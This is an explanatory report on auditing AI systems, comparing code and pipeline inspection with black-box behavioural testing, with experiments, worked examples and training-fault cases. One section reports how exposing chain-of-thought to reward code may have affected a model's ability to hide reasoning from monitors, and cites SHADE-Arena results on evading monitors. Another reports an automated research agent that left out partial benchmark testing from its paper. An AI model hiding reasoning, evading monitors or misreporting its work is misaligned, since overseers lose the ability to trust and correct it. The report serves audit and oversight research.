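# Combining source-level inspection with black-box behavioural testing of deployed AI systems

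## What does each method examine?

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system for faults and risks, and auditors have two broad ways to carry one out. In source-level inspection, they read the code, the data handling and the training procedure that produced the system. In behavioural testing, they send inputs to the running system and judge the outputs without looking inside. Both methods long predate modern AI, and software engineers know them as static and dynamic testing. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level curriculum of an international certification body for software testers, distinguishes them by whether the software is run, which happens only in dynamic testing.

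For an ordinary program, source-level inspection and black-box testing are two ways of examining the same thing, because the code people wrote is what runs. In an AI system, the answer a user sees depends not only on the developers' code but also on billions of learned parameters, the separate software that runs them, and the settings an operator chose.

### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in the system, such as a reversed comparison in a line of code. A failure is the wrong behaviour that appears when something triggers the fault. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) puts a step between the two. The fault produces an error, meaning a bad internal state, and a failure follows only if that state reaches the outside and makes the service incorrect. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, and some faults never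 do.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) follows an international standard in which an "error" can be a human mistake and so comes before the fault. Khlaaf also warns that these terms change meaning between standards. Fault and failure keep the same order in both accounts.

An inspector who notices the backwards comparison has found the fault itself, while a tester has found only a failure, which someone must then reproduce and trace to its cause. ISTQB adds that some types of defect can be found by only one of the methods. For instance, no test will reveal code that can never run. But a tester has at least seen the system fail, whereas inspection alone does not show that a fault causes harm.

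Both methods also depend on the written requirements being correct. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a service meets its specification but the specification describes the wrong thing. Checking the code or the outputs against that specification will not reveal the problem.

### From raw data to the user's screen

Most commercial developers keep most of the chain private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, training code, logs and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 language models along with the final models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain stage by stage.

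Inspection starts with the data. The team assembled a pool of more than 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) and trained on up to 5.9 trillion of them in the main stage. That is too much text to read, so inspecting the data mostly means reading the rules that decided what went in. For academic PDFs, the crawler collected 238 million documents, and successive filters left 108 million. One rule drops any document that consists of more than 30% tables. The filter for personal information uses a language model to check the first page of each document for sensitive details, so an inspector can tell, without running anything, that it would miss an identity number on page nine. A tester would learn of this gap only if the finished model happened to output the number.

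The training code turns the data into a model, and this stage involves many choices. To set the proportions of the data, the Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a statistical model to their scores and picked the mixture with the best predicted score. An inspector can read that procedure and the resulting proportions. Later, the team chose between checkpoints (saved versions of the model) partly by benchmark scores and partly by what Ettinger and colleagues call "vibe-tests", in which people read sample outputs and form an impression. That step leaves little code to read. A tester sees only the final model that this stage produces.

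Next comes the reward code. In reinforcement learning the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Olmo 3 has several such scoring programs:

- For mathematics, a rule-based checker compares the answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0.
- For programming, the scorer runs the model's code against test cases.
- For open-ended chat, another language model reads the reply and gives it a score between 0 and 1, with no reference answer to go by.

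An inspector can follow the mathematics checker line by line. For the chat scorer, an inspector can read only the judge's instructions, because the judging happens inside a second set of weights. Models wrote many of the programming test cases, along with sample solutions. The team kept a problem if its sample solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and then discarded the tests that the solution had failed. An inspector can tell from this rule alone that a test will survive if it shares its solution's mistake. A behavioural tester can't see the scores, only how the model behaves after being trained on them.

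All this produces the weights, of which Olmo 3 has 7 billion or 32 billion, depending on the version. According to ISTQB, people can review anything they can read and understand, but weights do not meet that standard. Researchers do study weights with special tools, but that work is neither source-level inspection nor behavioural testing. Behavioural testing reveals more about the weights than source-level inspection does, because every answer depends on them and so gives some evidence about them.

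A model's output depends on the software that runs it as well as on its weights. The Olmo team used one program to train the model and another, vLLM, to generate its attempts during reinforcement learning. Given the same weights, the two programs assigned different probabilities to the same text. The team corrected for this by multiplying the training loss by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap. The mismatch was a problem in training, and Ettinger and colleagues report no harm to users from it. An inspector can read the serving software if given access to it, but a review of the training pipeline normally ends before the serving stage. A tester's queries always pass through serving software and any filters around the model, but the tester cannot tell from the outputs what effect each component had.

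The operational configuration is the set of choices the operator makes when running the system. It covers which model a request goes to, the numerical precision, the default options, and the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions and precedes the user's input. These settings are often short and easy to read, but the operator controls them and can change them in an afternoon while the code and weights stay the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) lists configuration drift among the fast-changing things that need continuous automated monitoring. A tester observes only the configuration in use on the day of the test, on the servers that answered.

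The last part is the deployment context, which consists of the users, their data, the permissions the system holds, and the workflow and institution around it. Little of this is in the source files. An inspector can read contracts and permission lists if the audit covers them, and a tester can observe the context only to the extent that the test inputs resemble real use. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge one component in isolation and draw conclusions about the whole.

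### Why a trained model differs from an ordinary program

In a conventional program, developers write out the rules. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) contrasts this with a system that recognises cats using patterns it extracted from pictures of them, rather than any rule about cats.

The Olmo 3 training code shows how far this goes. For a prompt x, the model writes a group of G answers, y₁ to y_G, and the reward code gives each a score r. The training code then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

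A_i = r(x, y_i) − [r(x, y₁) + … + r(x, y_G)] / G

Suppose the model attempts an arithmetic problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage (score minus average) of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the code drops the group. Because the same code is used for algebra, programming and small talk, reading it shows how the model will acquire its behaviour but very little about what that behaviour will be.

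A wrong output therefore means something different in machine learning than in traditional software, where a mismatch between expected and actual output points to a bug. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) notes that a bug in a deep-learning program may lie in the program's own code, the framework underneath it, or the data. There may also be no bug at all. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) points out that many experts would call misclassification and statistical error features of machine learning, and that they tend to distrust a model with 100% accuracy because it has probably overfitted its training data. If a classifier is right 97 times in 100, there may be no line of code that anyone could correct to fix the other three errors. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and a pattern of wrong answers is better evidence.

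Repair differs as well. Correcting a faulty line in an ordinary program corrects the behaviour the next time the program runs, but correcting a fault in reward code after training has finished leaves the model's weights unchanged until someone trains it again.

### What the access terms mean

In practice, auditors examine what the developer gives them access to. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which argues that auditors need more than black-box access, distinguishes five kinds of access.

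| Access | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to design inputs, query the system and analyse its outputs |
| Grey-box | Limited internal information as well, such as the probabilities behind each word |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model indirectly, with no way to copy the weights |
| White-box | The weights, the activations (values the model computes on the way to an answer), the gradients (how a result would shift if the weights or inputs changed), and the ability to train the model further |
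| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, training settings, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results |

Behavioural testing needs black-box access, the lowest level on a scale that rises to white-box access. Source-level inspection needs outside-the-box access, which is separate from that scale. In Casper and colleagues' classification of techniques, full white-box access does not let an auditor use the source code, and outside-the-box access alone does not let an auditor run a test set. An auditor may well have the access needed for one method but not the other.

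Brundage and colleagues divide access more finely, into 37 types under six headings. Their list separates the production version of a model, with all its safety measures in place, from versions with few of them. It includes routing between models, system prompts and system logs, as well as board minutes, staff interviews and user complaints. It therefore covers the later stages of the chain far better than the five terms do. No entry names source code or reward code, and the closest is "architecture and training documentation". Brundage and colleagues call the list non-exhaustive, so the omission matters little, but an accurate description of a training procedure can still leave out the faulty line of code.

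"White-box" is the most confusing of these terms because software testers and AI auditors use it for different things. For testers, it means being able to see the code. NIST's *White Box Testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it as testing an application's internal structures or workings, while NIST's *black box testing* covers methods that examine what the application does and ignore its structure. White-box testing in this sense still involves running the program, and the tester reads the code to decide which inputs to try.

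In AI auditing, "white-box access" usually means access to a model's weights and activations, and an auditor who has it may never have seen the reward code. Casper and colleagues blur this distinction somewhat when they explain the limits of black-box methods by comparing them to judging software without reading its source code. Auditors also define the term differently. Brundage and colleagues include training data in white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as "outside-the-box" access. Anyone reading about a "white-box" audit should therefore check which files the auditors opened.

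### A support chatbot, stage by stage

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a support chatbot. A supplier fine-tuned a language model on the shop's old support chats. A retrieval tool searches the shop's help articles and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt before it answers. Last year the shop cut its refund period from 60 days to 30. Below is one hypothetical fault for each stage.

| Stage | Fault | What an inspector can read | What a tester can observe |
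|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Old chats that promise 60 days remain in the training set, because the date filter skips undated files | The filter rule and the number of undated files | "60 days", when the search finds no article |
| Training code | The program cuts each chat at a fixed length and loses the closing turns, where staff hand over hard cases | The cut-off | A chatbot that seldom offers a human in long chats |
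| Reward code | Any reply with a link in it earns full marks | The missing check on relevance | Confident replies with useless links |
| Weights | The model has learned that customers who mention a lawyer get a refund | No line of code; perhaps a pattern in the old chats | A promised refund, if the tester thinks of mentioning a lawyer |
| Serving software | When a search takes too long, the program passes on an empty result and the model answers from memory | The time-out rule, if the review covers serving code | "60 days", at busy hours only |
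| Operational configuration | The live search tool points to last year's help articles | One setting, which the shop holds and the supplier does not | "60 days" on the live site, "30 days" on the supplier's test server |
| Deployment context | The shop begins selling to hotels, whose contracts allow 14 days | The contracts, if anyone asks for them | "30 days", which looks correct |

Three of these faults produce the same answer, "60 days". A tester who sees it knows that something is wrong but cannot tell from the answer whether the shop should retrain the model, lengthen a time-out or change a setting. The time-out fault also needs the data fault to produce that answer. If the supplier had removed the old chats, the model might not have learned the 60-day promise, and a slow search might have ended in a harmless request to try again later.

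## What did experiments on ordinary software show about reading code and running it?

The chatbot example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often either method succeeds. Software engineers have measured this for ordinary programs since the 1970s. They give people short programs with known faults, assign each person a method and count the faults each person finds. None of the programs in the experiments below contained a trained model, which limits how far the results apply to AI audits.

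### An experiment with 74 programmers

Basili and Selby ran one of the classic experiments, reported in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985) and in a 1987 journal article. The participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland, in two groups, and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The four programs, each 145 to 365 lines long, were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list-handling functions and a program that maintained a database of references. They contained 34 faults in all, some made by the original programmers and others added deliberately.

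Each participant worked on three programs, with a different method for each:

- In code reading, participants had the source code and the specification, a written account of what the program should do. They worked out what each small block of code did, combined these into a description of the whole program, and compared that with the specification. They never ran the program.
- In functional testing, participants had the specification and a working copy of the program, but no source code. They sorted the possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then tried values from each class, especially at its edges. This is behavioural testing with black-box access.
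- In structural testing, participants read the source code to devise inputs that would run every statement at least once. Only afterwards did they get the specification and check the outputs against it.

The table gives the average number of faults found per program, with faults found per hour in brackets.

| Group | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students, 1982 | 4.10 (1.9) | 4.45 (1.6) | 3.28 (1.4) |
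| 13 students, 1983 | 3.00 (0.6) | 3.77 (1.2) | 3.08 (1.2) |
| 32 professionals, 1984 | 5.09 (3.3) | 4.47 (1.8) | 3.25 (1.8) |

Among the professionals, readers found the most faults, and found them at nearly twice the hourly rate of either kind of tester, even though the source code had no comments and most of the professionals' experience was with functional testing. In the first group of students, readers and functional testers did about equally well and found more faults than structural testers. In the second, the methods did not differ significantly in how many faults they found. Averaged over all 74 participants, readers found 54% of the faults and functional testers 55%, so only the professionals' results show an advantage for reading over functional testing.

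The methods also differed in the faults they were good for. These are the average percentages of each class that participants found, across all three groups:

| Class of fault | Faults | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface (a wrong assumption about something outside the module) | 13 | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Computation (a wrong calculation) | 8 | 71% | 64% | 59% |
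| Control (the program takes the wrong branch) | 7 | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Data (misuse of a data structure) | 3 | 21% | 28% | 27% |
| Initialisation (a wrong starting value) | 2 | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Cosmetic (a misspelt message) | 1 | 17% | 8% | 8% |

The difference between readers and functional testers was statistically significant for only two of these classes. Readers did better on interface faults, and functional testers did better on control faults. Two of the faults suggest why. The text formatter fills its empty input buffer with the letter "z", so it ignores any valid line that begins with "z". A reader can see that letter in the code, but a tester working from the specification has no particular reason to try it. The plotting routine marks the origin on every graph whether or not the user entered that point, and a tester could notice this on the first run.

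All 34 faults would show up in the output given the right input. Testers' inputs made 68% of the faults visible in the output on average, and the testers noticed only 70% of these, so they found about 48% of the total. The professionals' tests ran 97% of the statements on average, but this coverage did not correlate with the number of faults they found.

Functional testers also didn't know how well they had done. The professionals guessed on average that they had found 75% of the faults, when the true figure was 50%. Readers' guesses followed their actual results fairly closely (a correlation of 0.79), but functional testers' guesses had no correlation with theirs. Basili (1997) recalls in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* that over 90% of the participants thought afterwards that functional testing had worked best. A tester's own sense of having been thorough is therefore poor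 evidence of how many faults they found.

### Why the experiments disagree

Reading had done less well in two earlier experiments, both described in *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996). In Hetzel's 1976 experiment, with 39 students and professionals, readers did worse than testers. In Myers's 1978 experiment, with 59 software developers at IBM, the methods did not differ significantly in faults found, but review by teams of three took the most time per fault. Basili suggests that reading did badly because those readers had no defined technique. That explanation fits Myers's experiment, where the teams used an ad hoc method, but it fits Hetzel's less well, because his readers also built up a description of the program from its smallest blocks.

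Kamsties and Lott repeated the 1985 design ten years later with groups of 27 and 23 students and three C programs of about 270 lines each. They added a step in which participants found the line responsible for each failure. Lott and Rombach report that in the second group, the methods did not differ significantly in the share of failures observed, and functional testers were the fastest overall, even counting the time they needed to trace causes. Readers were slow to spot a problem but then needed very little extra time to locate it. These readers may not have matched NASA's professionals because they were less experienced, because the programs and programming language were different, or because Kamsties and Lott withheld the specification from readers until they had written their own.

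Roper, Wood and Miller (1997) ran another replication with 47 students, reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*. The methods again performed similarly overall, and which one did better depended on the program and its faults. Combining methods was consistently much more effective than using any single one.

*Detection or isolation of defects?* (Runeson and Andrews, 2003) compared inspection with structural testing. In the experiment, 30 students worked on two C programs with nine faults each. Testers detected more faults on average (3.3, against 2.4 for inspectors) but took longer, so the hourly rates did not differ significantly. Inspectors traced about 90% of the faults they found to the cause, against 80% for testers. The two methods also found different defects.

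Two years later the same researchers repeated the experiment at the same university with the same materials and 14 students. Testers and inspectors found almost the same number of faults (3.0 and 2.9), but testers took 152 minutes and inspectors 93. A different team in Finland then ran a version with new programs, less formal methods and a strict two-hour limit. Inspectors found 2.5 faults and testers 0.8. Runeson, Stefik and Andrews (2014) analysed all three experiments in *Variation Factors in the Design and Analysis of Replicated Controlled Experiments*. They identify time as a large source of the variation, but they can't say how much of the reversal in the third experiment came from the time limit, the programs, the methods or the people. Separating four such factors properly would take 16 experiments.

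Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) had already reviewed ten experiments and two case studies in *What do we know about defect detection methods*, and called the results somewhat inconclusive. They still recommended inspection for requirements and design, and testing for code. But the NASA professionals did better by reading code than by running it, so the ranking of the two methods is not stable. It is safer to conclude that one person using one method on a small program usually finds about half the faults or fewer, and that a second method tends to find some of the rest.

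### What does not carry over to trained models

The experiments are fairly direct evidence about the parts of an AI system that are ordinary programs. For example, someone who checks Olmo 3's mathematics scorer against a description of what it should accept is doing much the same job as the code readers in Basili and Selby's experiment.

The comparison does not hold for the model itself. In the 1985 experiment, either method could have found any of the 34 faults, because each fault was in the source code and could also appear in the output. Reading code cannot reveal a flaw that exists only in the weights. The participants also had a specification that defined the correct output, down to the 30-character limit on each line of formatted text. No document does that for everything a chatbot might say, so its testers have to use judgement. The researchers could calculate percentages only because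 they knew the faults in advance, whereas nobody has a complete list of the defects in a trained model. The 54% detection rate for inspection therefore cannot be applied to an AI audit. Basili and Selby did not claim that their findings extend directly to other testing environments, and they excluded faults in requirements and specifications.

The human weaknesses may carry over better to AI testing. The testers overlooked 30% of the visible faults even with an exact specification beside them. Judging free-form chatbot replies is harder, so people doing it probably overlook at least as much.

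### How much do two methods find together?

Suppose inspection finds 60% of the visible defects, meaning those within reach of the methods, and testing finds 50%. Suppose also that the methods are independent, so that testing is just as likely to find a defect that inspection missed as one that inspection found. Inspection misses 40% of the visible defects, and testing finds half of those, which brings the total to 80%:

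share found = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

*A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) bases a cost model on the same multiplication, where the chance that a fault survives is the product of each technique's chance of missing it.

If a fifth of all defects are visible to neither method, the 80% applies only to the other four fifths, and the total falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Out of 100 defects, the auditors find 64, miss 16 that they could have found, and cannot find the other 20. Longer inspection and more test cases can find some of the 16, but the auditors need a different method to find any of the 20.

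Independence is a strong assumption, and Wagner notes that analysts often ignore the dependencies between techniques. A common reason it fails is that some defects are easier to find by any method. Suppose half the visible defects are easy and half are hard. Inspection finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while testing finds 80% and 20%. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but together the methods find 98% of the easy defects and 44% of the hard ones, or 71% overall instead of 80%, because inspection has already found much of what testing finds.

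Specialisation has the opposite effect. If inspection finds 90% of one half of the faults and 30% of the other, while testing finds 20% and 80%, the averages stay the same but the combined total rises to 89%. Basili and Selby's figures show both patterns. Readers and functional testers all did well on computation faults and badly on data faults, which increases the overlap between what they find. They had different strengths on interface and control faults, which reduces it.

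The methods can also become dependent because people work differently when they know another check will follow. After the 1985 experiment, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory made code reading part of its development process and was surprised to see very little effect on defects. Basili reports a follow-up experiment in which developers read more effectively when they could not test afterwards. An inspector who finds 60% of defects when inspection is the only check may therefore find fewer in a combined audit.

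### Estimating how many defects remain

In a real audit nobody knows the total number of defects, so auditors can't directly calculate what share they have found. Capture-recapture methods estimate the total from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use them to count fish. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) evaluated such models for software in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*.

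Suppose inspection finds 20 defects, testing finds 15, and 5 of these are the same. Testing therefore found 5 of inspection's 20, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the defects, its 15 are a quarter of 60:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The auditors have found 30 different defects (20 + 15 − 5), so the estimate implies that another 30 remain. Because the overlap is so small, a slight change in it would change the estimate a lot. The estimate would be 75 if the methods had shared four defects, and 50 if they had shared six. The auditors also have to decide which findings match. A tester who gets the answer "60 days" from the furniture shop's chatbot has not necessarily found the same defect as an inspector who reports the date filter.

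Dependence distorts the estimate because the formula assumes that any overlap is due to chance. If there are 100 visible defects in the earlier example of easy and hard defects, inspection finds 60, testing finds 50, and they share 39. The estimate is 60 × 50 / 39, or about 77. The auditors have found 71 different defects and would conclude that about six remain, when the true number is 29. With the specialised methods, the overlap is only 21 and the estimate rises to 143, compared with the true total of 100.

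The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low when many defects are visible to only one method. For example, testers can find flaws that exist only in a model's weights, but inspectors cannot, so those flaws never appear on both lists. If the two lists share no defects, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

Defects that neither method could ever find do not affect the calculation, because they appear on neither list. For example, if the inspectors read only the training code and the testers query a separate test copy, neither group can find a wrong setting on the live servers. The estimate would be 60 whether the system had no such defects or several hundred.

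## Which defects does inspection of the training pipeline find that testing misses?

A training pipeline can contain a serious fault and still produce a model that works fairly well. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, and the loss usually falls even if some of the data is wrong or some of the weights never change. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of large language models. In September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning the run continued without an error message while the loss fell as usual.

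Testers who receive only the finished model have no undamaged version to compare it with, so they may mistake a damaged model for a mediocre one. An inspector can look for the damage where it arises by checking the pipeline's stages in order.

### Data, labels and the test split

Inspection starts by checking where the training data came from and who or what labelled it. A typical fault is a batch of records with outdated or wrong labels. Testing can miss this fault because developers often set aside part of the same data as the test set. If the same wrong label appears in both parts, a model that has learned the mistake is scored as correct when it repeats it.

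Both ordinary programs and AI models can help with this check. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compares an AI auditor with a checking program based on the data's documentation, using 140 data items with planted faults. The program flagged 92 of the faulty items and the auditor flagged 65. Both flagged 45 of the same items, so together they found 112. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total number of faulty items as 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133, which is close to the true total of 140. The program flagged none of the clean items, and the auditor flagged 2.9% of them.

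Next, the inspector checks how the developers separated training data from test data. Leakage, where information from the test reaches the model during training, is especially troublesome for testers because it corrupts the score they rely on.

Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions, and a test contains 1,000 questions. By accident, 200 of them were also in the training data, and the model gets 99% of those right:

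reported score = 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 99% = 75.8%

Rerunning the test gives the same inflated score. If a rival model with no leaked questions scores 73%, a buyer who compares the two scores will pick the worse model. A tester who writes 1,000 new questions will get about 70%, give or take three points, and will suspect a problem, although the new questions might just be harder. If only 20 questions had leaked, the score would be 70.6%, which a new test of that size could not distinguish from 70%. An inspector who compares the training data with the test questions will find the 20 copies, unless someone has reworded them.

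Leakage can occur even when no record appears in both the training and test data. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) re-examines a study that reported near-perfect recognition of hand gestures for rescue drones, and concludes that the score is consistent with the same people having appeared in both sets. A model trained and tested this way may do well on people in its training data and badly on other people. Several language models identified the problem from the published paper alone, but this was a single case.

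Leakage is common in research. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) cites a 2023 review by Kapoor and Narayanan that documented leakage errors affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. In a later analysis, 45% of the brain-imaging studies examined used procedures consistent with leakage.

### Preprocessing and the loss

Preprocessing, which converts raw records into the numbers a model trains on, can leak information too. In one of Samsonau's examples, the code joins the training and test data, calculates the mean and spread of the combined data, and uses them to rescale both sets. The rescaled training data then contains information about the test data. The correct version differs by only a few lines, which calculate the mean and spread from the training data alone.

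For a chatbot, preprocessing also sets the loss mask, which determines which parts of each conversation the model learns from. Wen and colleagues found that the mask for one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, left out the marker that ends a reply, so further training did not teach the model to stop. The model still learned from the rest of each conversation, and the loss fell normally. A tester might notice overlong replies, but a model that already ended its replies correctly before this training might show no symptom for some time.

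Other faults waste data or effort without producing any strange behaviour. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an input program that returned only the first item of each batch, so the model never saw much of its training data. In another run that Wen and colleagues checked, the number format was too coarse to record small changes, so 92% of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed stayed the same. The loss looked normal in this run too. Someone testing either model would see only that it was less capable than it might have been.

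### The reward code that could read Claude's reasoning

An inspector of reward code needs to know what information the code receives as well as how it calculates a score. Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. Developers read this text, often with the help of other AI models, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the reward code scores the reasoning as well as the answer, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the text weaker evidence of what the model is doing.

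In a note on the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview disclosed that an error in some training environments, which are tasks packaged with their reward code, had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task, all in three sub-domains: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error had affected the training of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

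Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. The effect depends largely on the reward code involved. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total would give the same score regardless of the reasoning. But in some cases the reasoning was passed to preference models, which are AI models that rate replies, and these could give an attempt a lower score if Mythos Preview admitted in its reasoning to cutting a corner.

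Behavioural tests can measure how well Mythos Preview hides things, but they cannot show what difference the training error made. One of Anthropic's tests, SHADE-Arena, asks a model to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview wrote long reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic does not attribute the rise to the error, and a more capable model might do better at this anyway. Opus 4.6 is the obvious model to compare it with, but its training had the same error. To learn the error's effect, Anthropic would have to repeat the training without it.

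Anthropic does not say how it found the error, and it has redacted some of the surrounding text to protect intellectual property. The case is good evidence that a fault can remain in reward code across three models without a known symptom, but it is not evidence that anyone found the fault by reading the code.

Before training, Anthropic was already checking its environments for reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task properly) and for mismatches between a task's instructions and its scoring. These checks found many problems, but Anthropic says they missed some and has not measured how effective they are. In a separate audit, an early version of Mythos Preview rated every environment on how much it might encourage the model to seek power, and people reviewed all those that scored above 5 out of 100. As Anthropic describes them, neither the checks nor the audit covered what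 information the reward code could access.

Anthropic writes that errors in its training and other processes posed no significant safety risk with this model, but that its standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models". Outside critics agree about the process. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* quotes an earlier criticism of Anthropic, that nobody can trust a company's safety assessments if its procedures can't ensure development goes to plan. The critics expect such mistakes to become more likely as AI systems do more of the development work. They also credit Anthropic for reporting the error openly.

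Redwood, an AI safety research group, reviewed a similar error at OpenAI, where AI graders had seen the reasoning of models in training, including in 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the error by building a system to detect such exposure and running it over past training runs. It then measured whether the exposure had changed the graders' scores or made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and found no clear effect on either. Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. It also warned against focusing too much on this one error, because models can pick up unreliable reasoning in other ways, such as by training on the outputs of earlier models.

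### How many episodes should an inspector check?

An inspector can look for this kind of error by opening saved episodes and reading exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is:

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%

If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. If only 0.01% are faulty, the chance of missing them all is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one faulty episode, an inspector needs to check 36 random episodes at the higher rate and about 30,000 at the lower one.

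These figures assume that the inspector recognises a faulty episode when they see it. An inspector looking only for reward hacks could read all 100 episodes and never ask why the reward code received the model's reasoning as an input.

Random sampling is also inefficient when faults cluster, as they did at Anthropic. Stratified sampling divides the episodes into groups and draws some from each. Suppose a developer has 200 environments, and every episode in one small environment is faulty. These episodes make up 0.01% of the total. Five checks in each environment, or 1,000 in all, are certain to find the fault, whereas 1,000 random checks would miss it about 90% of the time. Even if the fault affected only half the episodes in that environment, five checks there would miss it about 3% of the time. Reward code can change partway through training, so the inspector should also draw episodes from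 different dates. To estimate the overall fault rate from such a sample, the inspector must weight each environment by its share of all episodes.

Another check requires much less reading. The inspector takes a saved episode, changes the reasoning but not the answer or actions, and runs the reward code on both versions. If a rule-based scorer gives them different scores, it must be using the reasoning. Adding a confession of cheating might lower the score sharply even if swapping one harmless passage for another changes nothing.

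AI graders complicate this check because they can give different scores to the same input. Suppose a grader's marks out of 10 typically vary by one point from run to run, and including the reasoning in the input shifts its average mark by 0.1. The inspector would need to run the grader about 1,600 times on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

Rare effects are even harder to detect by testing. Redwood imagines a model that mentions misaligned goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and a grader that lowers its score only in those episodes. If 1.5% of all episodes are affected, the grader would penalize the model in 15 of every million. OpenAI's published measurements could not rule this out, yet it might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning those goals. It helps to read the code as well, because an inspector who traces the reasoning text through the code can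 see that it reaches the grader, however small or rare its effect on the score.

### Checkpoints and evaluation code

Developers save many versions of a model during training and then choose one. A typical fault is to choose the version with the best test score and then report that score. Suppose ten versions would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, their scores will typically vary by about 1.4 points by chance, and the best of the ten will average about 72%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because versions from the same training run tend to make the same mistakes. The chosen model is as good as the others, so nothing about its behaviour looks wrong, but an inspector can see from the selection script that the team used the test to choose it.

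Faults can also arise when a program saves or loads a checkpoint. Wen and colleagues describe a case in which a program loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the rows and columns swapped in part of every expert, a component that handles some of the model's work. The tables of weights were square, so they still fitted after the swap. Training began with a loss of 17.08 instead of the 1.48 that a correct load would have given, but the loss then fell and the run passed its stability checks. An AI agent found the mistake by reading the conversion code, and a comparison with a reference version confirmed it.

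A fault in the evaluation code, the last stage of the pipeline, changes the reported score but not the model. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examined systems that automate machine-learning research. Inspection of the code written by one of them, Agent Laboratory, revealed that it had tested its method on only part of the benchmark. The reason recorded in the system's logs was faster training or prototyping, but its paper did not mention the partial testing.

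In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The card had described a change to the grading of one benchmark that was not yet in place when Anthropic ran the published tests. An outsider who followed the original description could have got a different score even if neither party had misjudged the model.

Checking a published score against the logs can miss a wrong result that appears in both. Dong built 49 research reports that disagreed with their own results files or logs, and 25 whose wrong results matched both. A program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 mismatched reports and none of the other 25. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

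### Automatic checks for silent training errors

*Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) used earlier fault studies and programmers' questions on Stack Overflow to list common training mistakes, and turned the list into automatic checks for programs written with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Such lists take work to maintain, because someone has to write each rule and update it as the libraries change.

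TrainCheck, built by Jiang and colleagues, infers its own rules. It records what happens inside training programs known to work, looks for patterns that always hold, and identifies the conditions under which they hold. It then monitors a new training run and reports any violation. This is dynamic testing, but it needs the training code, so an auditor with only black-box access cannot use it.

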